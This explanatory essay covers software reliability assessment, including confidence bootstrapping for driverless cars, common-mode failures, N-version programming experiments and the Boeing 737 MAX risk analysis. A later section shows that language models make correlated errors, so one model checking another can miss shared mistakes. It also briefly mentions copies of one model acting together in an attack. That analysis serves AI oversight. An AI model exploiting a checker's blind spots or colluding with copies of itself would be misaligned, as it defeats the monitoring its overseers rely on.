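| 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

For short periods, most of the assessor's confidence can come from the operating record. An assessor who initially gives the system only a 7% chance of being fault-free can still be 95% confident that it will not fail during further use equal to 4% of its past use. But keeping the risk of failure below 1% for as much use as the system has already had requires a prior probability of fault-freeness, f, of 0.96. For ten times as much use, f must be 0.99, so the assessor needs nearly all the required confidence before the record begins.

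### Starting small

Bishop and colleagues use the term *confidence bootstrapping* for a process in which a little confidence justifies a little use, and each stage without an accident then justifies a larger one. Rushby and his co-authors illustrate it with an airliner. Test flights before certification might number about 1,000, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by the time they wrote. No plausible f would let 1,000 flights justify much confidence about 62 million. But to certify the type, regulators need confidence only for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, r has grown, and it can support the next six months with a larger fleet.

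With f = 0.9, the 1,000 test flights would support 5,000 more with a 94% chance of no failure. If none of those failed, the combined 6,000 flights would support another 30,000 with the same chance of no failure.

Multiplying these guarantees together gives too pessimistic a result. Four doublings at 97.4% each would give 89.9%, which is below the 90% floor that holds for any amount of use. Each guarantee is based on the least favourable fault for its stage. That fault differs from stage to stage, so no single program can have the worst value of q at every stage.

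Proceeding in stages also doesn't lower the total risk as someone would judge it before the system is first used. If the software has a fault that will eventually cause a crash, a slow start delays the crash without removing the fault. Stages help if something less serious happens first, so that operators can withdraw the system. What operators count as a failure therefore matters. Bishop and colleagues would ideally count any event that could have led to an accident, such as a car leaving its permitted safety margins, though they accept that operators may record only serious accidents reliably. If the first sign of a fault is the catastrophe itself, the main benefit of stages is that fewer vehicles are on the road when it happens.

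### How fast a fleet can grow

The formulas measure use in trips or miles, but a regulator has to decide in months. If an assessor has enough prior confidence to predict five times the past use, a fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can run for another ten. A growing fleet reaches the same limit sooner. When cars join at a steady rate, their combined use grows with the square of time, so if t is the time since production began and h is the further time covered,

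(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², which gives h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

where k is the multiple of past use that the record supports. For k = 5, a year of safe operation covers about another year and a half, whatever the production rate. If combined use instead doubles every six months, the period covered is stuck at about 15 months, however long the fleet has run.

A jump in production sharply shortens the period covered. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted environment, such as a mine, for two years and then adds ten a month. When production starts, the period drops to about ten months. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15.4 months. The assessor in this example starts with f = 0.92, which might be defensible for a simple vehicle doing a limited job.

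For cars sold to the public, Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be substantially confident that the system is free of faults. They instead use 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres. Over a short enough trial, accidents at that rate are so unlikely that the assessor can treat the rate as zero. At 10,000 km a month per car, this approximation holds for about the first 100 car-months. If one car completes a month without an accident, three cars can be driven the next month with a 90% chance that none of them has an accident. The fleet can then grow to nine, but the approximation fails long before it reaches the size of a commercial taxi service.

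Even a very small p makes a failure likely once a fleet has driven enough miles, while a p of exactly zero does not. If an assessor is 90% confident that p is at most ε, the probability of surviving n uses is at least 0.9 × (1 − ε)^n, instead of the 0.9 that would follow from 90% confidence that p is zero. Even if ε is one death per 10 billion miles, about a hundred times better than human drivers, this lower bound falls to 33% after 10 billion miles. Such prior confidence would still shorten road testing. Bishop and colleagues report that an assessor who already has 90% confidence in roughly that rate needs 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to be 95% confident that the cars match human drivers.

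### After a failure

In the simplest version of the method, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however long the system has run. The failure proves that the software was not fault-free, and nothing else in the assessor's stated beliefs rules out a q close to 1. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, argue that zero is the right answer if the assessor has no evidence that faulty software would still be reliable.

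To avoid it, the assessor must say more about p, for example by assigning probabilities to several ranges of it. Salako and Muhammad derive the worst case for any set of ranges. In one of their comparisons, an observer with a uniform prior needs 4,602 uses without failure to be 99% confident that 46 future uses will also be free of failure. A cautious assessor accepts only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and assumes the worst within each range. This assessor needs 46,861 uses without failure for the same confidence. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

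After a failure, operators often fix the fault and start counting again. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

The evidence needed after a failure also depends on whether the record includes the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should override its planned manoeuvre, and that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who ignores the type of mistake would need about 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who distinguishes the two types and can set a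 minimum rate for each would need about 10 trillion. If the assessor distinguishes them but cannot set minimum rates, no number of further correct decisions is enough, because one type of mistake might have seemed impossible until it happened.

### New seasons, new cities and new software

The calculations so far assume that future use resembles past use and that the software stays the same. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that a constant accident rate, as in the RAND study, is appropriate when neither the vehicle nor its conditions change, but that developers expect their cars to keep learning.

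Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle course between reusing all the old evidence and discarding it. They consider a car that has driven in a city through winter and will next drive there in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter traffic scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor is also initially 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season.

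The aim is to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to 89.9%. Those winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 more summer scenarios would, and further winter driving adds less and less.

The old evidence therefore keeps about an eighth of its value in a favourable case, where the conditions get easier and the car doesn't change. A company that moves from a dry, sunny city to a snowy one would struggle to justify believing that the new conditions are no worse. The target is also modest, because a car that failed in one scenario in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 scenarios, though most such failures might be harmless.

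Confidence that software is fault-free can remain valid after some changes that make a failure rate useless. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that this confidence depends only on the range of situations and the responses they require, not on how often each situation occurs. If rain becomes more common, software that handles rain correctly is still fault-free. The confidence may not carry over to a new city that adds trams to the range, because the software may not handle them correctly.

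Software updates are harder to deal with. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave them to future work, and Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper restricts its results to the periods between significant updates. An update sent to every car overnight undoes the benefit of starting small, because the whole fleet then runs software with no record of its own. If the assessor can't show that the old record still applies, a guarantee of 97.4% drops back towards f, and the assessor must justify f again. Sending each update to a few cars first restores the stages but slows repairs.

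### When a clean run means less than it seems

Successive miles are not independent, because weather, traffic and road layout persist from one mile to the next. A car may have a long run of easy driving and then make many mistakes in a short time. This clustering makes a clean record weaker evidence that p is small.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent clustering with one extra number, the chance that a failure follows a failure. In the extreme case this chance is 1, and whatever happens on the first use happens on all the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then 1 − p, where p is the chance that any one use fails, regardless of n. If p is 10%, the chance of a million successes in a row is 90%, whereas it would be practically zero if the uses were independent. They conclude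 that ignoring this possibility can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad applies the idea to the car's monitor. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but then falls and eventually approaches zero. This happens because even a good monitor has some small failure rate in their model. If its uses are independent, a long enough run without failure becomes very unlikely, and persistent easy conditions become the better explanation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that an assessor who begins with too little confidence should not test at all, since good results will eventually reduce that confidence.

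The floor f does not require independence. Software with no relevant fault will not fail, whatever order the conditions come in, so 90% confidence that the software has no such fault still guarantees at least a 90% chance of survival. The higher figure of 97.4% does assume independence, because calculating it involves treating each past success as separate evidence.

### Where the confidence could come from

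The argument then depends on the value of f, which Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support. A developer might have made a series of similar products, by the same process, that all proved fault-free. Or it might know how many faults there are to begin with and what share its checks usually catch, and calculate the chance that none remain. Both approaches require an exact count of the faults in past products, and nobody can be sure of that count, because a product that has run for years without failing may still have a fault.

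Strigini and Povyakalo answer by treating such products as having a p of nearly zero, which is enough for any limited amount of use. Rushby and his co-authors propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of requirements would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those requirements address. Certifiers' answers may be inaccurate, though. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Certifiers see few products and may wait decades for a result.

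Past failures give some reason to be cautious about high values. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had gone through expensive development and checking.

In a driverless car, the best candidate for a high f is probably a small safety system separate from the software that learns. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* says such systems have simple jobs, like bringing the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues reply that dangers can be hard to detect, and that nobody can measure how well a safety system works except with the particular car it protects. The system may work exactly as specified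 and still miss the situations that its car handles badly.

Stopping is also safe only if few cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's taxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service in the city. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind.

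This was a common-mode failure, and miles driven on ordinary days would have given little warning of it. If 1,000 cars each need help for one minute in 1,000, independently of one another, they keep one staff member busy on average. If they all need help in the same minute, the company needs 1,000 staff members.

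## Separately written programs and language models that fail together

Waymo's cars all requested help at once because they ran the same software and encountered the same dark traffic lights. One remedy is to use different systems, for example by having separate teams write separate programs, or by using one company's language model to check another's. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre ones together could achieve a failure rate lower than anyone can demonstrate for a single program. But experiments with programs in the 1980s and measurements of language models in 2025 both found that errors coincide far more often than they would if they were independent, and a short mathematical argument explains why.

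### When multiplying is valid

For any system A and its backup B, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

Engineers replace the last factor with B's ordinary failure probability. This is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that A's failure makes B's no more or less likely. Anything that makes both more likely to fail on the same occasion breaks this assumption, even if different people built A and B or the two stand in different rooms.

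Butler and Finelli consider the independence assumption reasonable for electronic parts that break down physically, provided that the parts have separate housings and power supplies and good shielding. In their example, three programs vote on every output, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing per execution. The system fails only if at least two programs fail together. If the programs run once a second and fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 10^-8 per hour. Without assuming independence, they put it anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100.

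Nuclear engineers use a simple correction called the *beta-factor model*. It applies to channels, which are complete sets of equipment that can each do the same job, such as a pump with its own motor. The model divides a channel's failure probability, Q, into a part peculiar to that channel and a part due to causes that disable every channel. The shared fraction is β. For two channels,

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

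With Q = 10^-3 and β = 0.1, the first term is 10^-4 and the second is less than 10^-6. The channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands. A third channel barely helps, because it shrinks only the second term. Halving β halves the risk, so separating the channels is usually better than adding more.

Analysts estimate β from past failures at similar plants, such as those caused by contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance error. The estimate therefore leaves out shared causes that have never occurred. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and left only one generator working, at the sixth reactor. Three other reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

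If a reactor has two generators that each fail on 1 demand in 100, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 if their failures are independent. During the flood, losing both was almost certain. Some of the plant's generators had a different design, cooled by air instead of pumped seawater, and stood high enough to stay dry, but the water reached the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. The same earthquake created the need for the generators and caused the wave that disabled them.

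### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Separating the channels doesn't protect against software mistakes, because every copy of the program contains them. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, dates the idea to 1978. One enthusiast suggested that voting would make careful development unnecessary, so buyers could order programs by mail from hobbyists. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

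The argument for the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently, which nobody had tested rigorously until the mid-1980s. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

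Six of the programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure probability was 0.0007. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, and three or more would probably never have done so. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including 704 on which three or more failed and two on which eight failed. Knight and Leveson's test gave a score of 100.5, above the threshold of 2.33 for rejecting independence at the 99% level.

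One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them, so the shared failures were not due to one university's teaching. The shared faults tended to be mathematical misunderstandings rather than simple slips, such as a wrong letter in an array index. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others knew that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that this is also true if the angle is 180 degrees.

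Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 70 inputs in 100,000 for a single program to about 4 for a three-program system. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program system would have failed on about 0.1 in 100,000.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They objected that the programmers were students following a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a six-page specification for such a small program left little room for diversity. In a later UCLA study, six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only two of those faults were identical.

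In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. The 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. UCLA's 64-page specification was longer because it prescribed the algorithms, which left programmers less freedom to write different programs. Using professionals might not have helped either. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

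They also argued that the test should be whether programs fail on the same input, not how many identical faults they contain, because a voter compares outputs. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs. The UCLA group had not published the analysis needed to test whether failures were independent.

A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, answered the objection about method more directly with another experiment, testing 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. According to Knight and Leveson, the average program in that study failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average three-program system on 0.02%.

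These experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for the problem they studied. Independence could hold better for other programs, but Butler and Finelli explain why no experiment could show this for very reliable ones. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, there is a 92% chance that nobody has seen a joint failure. Assuming independence would then give an estimated joint failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

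### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together. They consider all the programs that qualified people might write to one specification. For any input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on x, which measures how difficult x is. The average of θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure probability of a typical program.

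Now choose two of the programs at random. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance. Since a variance can't be negative, pairs of programs fail together at least as often, on average, as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the first program's failure suggests that the input is hard, which makes the second more likely to fail too.

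Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs, and if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in a million. But on a hard input, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. Since 1% of inputs are hard, both fail on 1 in 10,000 inputs overall, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

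The beta-factor model gave the same answer for β = 0.1, but the two models differ once there is a third channel:

| Assumption, with each channel failing once in 1,000 | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| One failure in ten has a cause that disables every channel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% of inputs are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of them | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

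Extra versions therefore help if each has some chance of getting a hard input right, but not against a flood that stops all of them.

In Knight and Leveson's counts, both programs in a pair failed on about 13 inputs in a million, averaged over all pairs. That is more than 20 times the rate of about 0.5 in a million that p² implies. If one program failed on an input, another had about a 2% chance of failing on it as well, instead of the 0.07% expected if failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 2%.

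Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the hardest inputs makes a tenth of all programs fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure probability below 10^-9, but it takes 17 programs because the failures are concentrated on the same inputs.

Voting can also make failure more likely. Suppose there is one input in 100,000 that 60% of programmers would get wrong. A single program then has a 6 in a million chance of failing for this reason. A vote among a very large number of programs almost always returns the majority's wrong answer on that input, so the chance rises to 10 in a million.

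### Making the difficulties differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. An input that is hard to handle with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own measure of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. In the earlier example, if the hard 1% of inputs for A does not overlap with the hard 1% for B, the two never fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case for such a pair, when exactly the same inputs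 are hard under both methods and the covariance becomes a variance.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware, with operating environments in place of inputs. In a flood, for example, every low-lying generator is likely to fail. Generators on high ground, with their own switchgear, would be likely to fail in a different set of environments.

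Engineers can't use the formula to determine which methods have a negative covariance, and measuring the covariance for very reliable programs is subject to the same limits on testing as before. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to assign methods for certain systems that need only one working version. They found no equally simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, except under conditions nobody can check in practice.

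Industry has therefore adopted diverse software without knowing how much it helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, knew of no catastrophe caused by software design faults in safety-critical systems that used diverse software. They considered this only weak evidence that diversity helps, since even single versions in such industries are very reliable. Airbus used diverse programs in its A320, A330 and A340 but did not rely on them for certification. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have limited the discussions between software and system engineers that help to catch wrong requirements.

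An approach that takes less work is to vary the inputs instead of the program. Littlewood and his co-authors report that Paul Ammann and John Knight reran programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment on slightly altered versions of the inputs that had made them fail. The chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. Small changes can avoid a fault that affects a few isolated inputs, but not one that affects a whole region of them.

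### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Writing N programs used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code notes that language models have cut the cost so much that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. People also use different models to answer the same question or to check each other's work. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes, which is doubtful because developers train them on much of the same public text.

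In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the models' published answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected from random errors | Average agreement when both are wrong |
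| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

The highest agreement was sometimes between models from different companies. Two Helm models, one from Google and one from Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. If each was wrong 22% of the time and their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 5% of questions. Kim and his co-authors knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

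They then used a regression to separate the effects of developer, design and accuracy. On Hugging Face, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, will agree about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore provide less diversity than expected.

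Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. Exam writers make some wrong options tempting, so even unrelated people would not spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. Where the answer key is wrong, two good models may agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. These questions account for a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors, which could explain part of the trend. The measure also shows how similar the errors are when both models are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

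Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers both. They start with the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns. They then calculate c_exp, the agreement expected from independent models that are right equally often. Their measure is

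κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 for models that always agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would both be right on about 81% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If two models with the same accuracy instead agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.46.

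Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. This supports the result of Kim and colleagues, although both teams used the same family of exam questions, so a flaw in those questions could affect both results. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. If the trend has continued, today's best models share even more errors, but exam results from 2025 cannot show how many more.

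Shared judgements also persist when many models are involved. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the 20 rankings had been unrelated. Some of these shared rejections were presumably correct, but an applicant whom one model had misjudged had a far lower chance of an interview with the other 19 employers than independent rankings would have given.

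### Using one model to check another

Early advocates of N-version programming hoped to save money on testing by running two programs on the same inputs and treating an answer as correct whenever they agreed. As Knight and Leveson noted, this method can't detect an error that both programs make. Developers face the same problem when they use one language model to grade another, because a grader prone to the same error will mark the wrong answer as right.

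Kim and colleagues measured the effect by using the most accurate model from each company as a judge. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. They underestimated more accurate models because they marked some of those models' right answers as wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of written answers to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but the link remained for every judge after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the small Qwen model had got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model had got 51%.

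The same dependence can make an estimate of total risk too low. Suppose an agent makes a catastrophic mistake in one run in 10,000, and a second model checks every run before anything takes effect. In tests, the checker misses 1% of mistakes. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected catastrophe per million runs, or a total risk of about 1% over 10,000 runs. Now suppose a tenth of the agent's real mistakes come from misconceptions that the checker shares, and the checker misses all of these. Its true miss rate is then about 11%, and the total risk over 10,000 runs is about 10%. Adding a second checker with the same misconceptions would hardly reduce that risk.

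The calculation therefore needs the checker's miss rate on the mistakes this agent makes. By the rule of three, the checker would have to catch all of about 300 real mistakes to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 1%. An agent that makes one mistake per 10,000 runs would need about 3 million runs to produce that many. Testers can plant mistakes instead, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. Without evidence about real mistakes, the only safe upper bound on the rate of undetected catastrophes is the agent's failure rate, which is the same bound that would apply without a checker.

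This calculation covers only unintended errors that happen to coincide. Copies of one model can also act together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Human reviewers' errors may not be independent either, since two pilots can misread the same alarm.

A checker from another developer may share fewer misconceptions with the agent, though the Helm results suggest that the gain can be small. A different kind of check helps more. Littlewood and colleagues describe *functional diversity*, in which subsystems do the same job using different principles and inputs, such as aircraft instruments that measure altitude by different physical effects. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a short conventional program that refuses any payment above a fixed limit, whatever reason the agent gives.

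Such a program can also make it valid to multiply probabilities again, because it might have no faults. If an assessor is justifiably 99% sure that the payment limiter has no faults, the chance of an excessive payment is at most 1% of the chance that the agent attempts one. This holds no matter how much the inputs that are hard for the agent overlap with those that are hard for the limiter, as long as a fault in the limiter would not make the agent more likely to attempt an excessive payment. Nobody could claim 99% confidence that a language model has no faults, since even the best ones make visible mistakes.

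## The Boeing 737 MAX and a risk calculation that relied on pilots

Pilots can act as a check on an airliner's software by noticing a fault and switching off the faulty system. On the Boeing 737 MAX, safety depended on their doing so within seconds. A flight-control function called MCAS could push the nose down because of one bad sensor, and two aircraft crashed this way, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, the FAA calculated that about 15 more would follow over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software, even on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. Nuclear engineers have spent decades developing methods for estimating such rates, and many of them refuse to accept very small human error rates, even when a calculation produces them.

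### One sensor and four seconds

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When the angle was too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It took the angle from a single sensor. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. DeFazio and Larsen, who led an investigation by the US House of Representatives, report that a Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

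Boeing relied on the crew to deal with such a failure. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing and the FAA assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. A prompt response would make the consequences mild, so Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", with a limit of one failure in 100,000 flight hours instead of one in a billion.

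A Boeing test pilot had already shown that four seconds might not be enough. In a simulator in late 2012, he took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Airline pilots were less prepared than the test pilot because most had never heard of MCAS. The FAA had agreed in 2016, at Boeing's request, to leave it out of the flight manual.

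The symptoms did not match the procedure well either. John Cox, a former airline pilot, explained at a December 2019 hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that another system on the 737 routinely moves the stabiliser by itself, so movement alone does not indicate a fault. A bad sensor also sets off a stall warning and other alerts at the same time.

In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS did not depend on a single part, because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". The second layer of protection therefore depended on pilots' compliance, but the pilots did not know what they were protecting against.

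### Fifteen more crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots of the runaway-stabiliser procedure without mentioning MCAS. On 3 December its staff completed an estimate of the risk to the rest of the fleet, using the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). For a fault that occurs at random, the calculation is a multiplication:

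expected crashes = faults per flight hour × flight hours per aircraft per year × number of aircraft × years in service × share of crews who fail to respond

The House committee reports that the FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a life of 30 years and one crew in 100 failing to respond properly. On those assumptions, the FAA estimated more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the figure as 15.4 crashes, but over about 45 years. Both periods could be right if Boeing delivered the aircraft over 15 years and each flew for 30.

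The other figures imply about one fault in every 280,000 flight hours. If one fault in 100 ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes imply 1,540 faults, and 4,800 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year fly 432 million hours in 30 years. That fault rate is within the limit for a "major" failure. But these faults could destroy the aircraft, and to keep such crashes below one in a billion hours, crews would have to fail less than once in 3,600 faults. The FAA assumed they would fail once in 100, a rate 36 times higher.

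Since the cumulative hazard was 15.4, the chance that an unmodified fleet would have no further crash of this kind was about 1 in 5 million. But the FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and meant the analysis to set the timetable for that fix, according to Good Morning America. The fleet was also still small, at 387 aircraft by March 2019. If an average of about 400 were in service over the eight months from the analysis to the fix, they would have had about three faults. If one crew in 100 failed to handle the fault, the chance of a crash in that time would have been about 3%.

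Both the lifetime total and the short-term risk depend directly on the assumption about crews:

| Share of crews who fail | Expected crashes in 30 years | Average time between crashes | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 20 years | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 2 years | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 5 months | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 10 weeks | 25% |
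| 1 in 2 | 770 | 2 weeks | 76% |

A regulator could hardly defend a 25% risk, though it might defend a 3% risk for eight months, which is still high by the standards of modern aviation.

### The second crash and the redesign

By December 2018 investigators knew of two flights with the fault, one of which was the Lion Air flight that crashed. The day before the crash, the same aircraft had the fault on its way from Bali to Jakarta. According to Indonesia's final accident report, that crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. If crews fail 1 time in 100, the chance of at least one failure in two faults is about 2%. One failure in two is still only weak evidence against the assumption, because the FAA did its analysis only after a crash, and other crews might have dealt with the fault without anyone hearing about it.

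Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA's figures imply about one sensor fault in the fleet in the three months after the analysis, and one is known to have occurred. The estimated fault rate therefore seems reasonable, but the assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to handle a fault does not. Under that assumption, the chance of another crash by 10 March was about 1%, compared with about 37% if half of crews failed.

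The crash also showed that following the main step of a procedure may not be enough. Ethiopia's investigators reported that the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor but could not then turn the stabiliser by hand. The crew apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An estimate of how often crews fail has to include those who follow the procedure too late, or in conditions where it no longer works.

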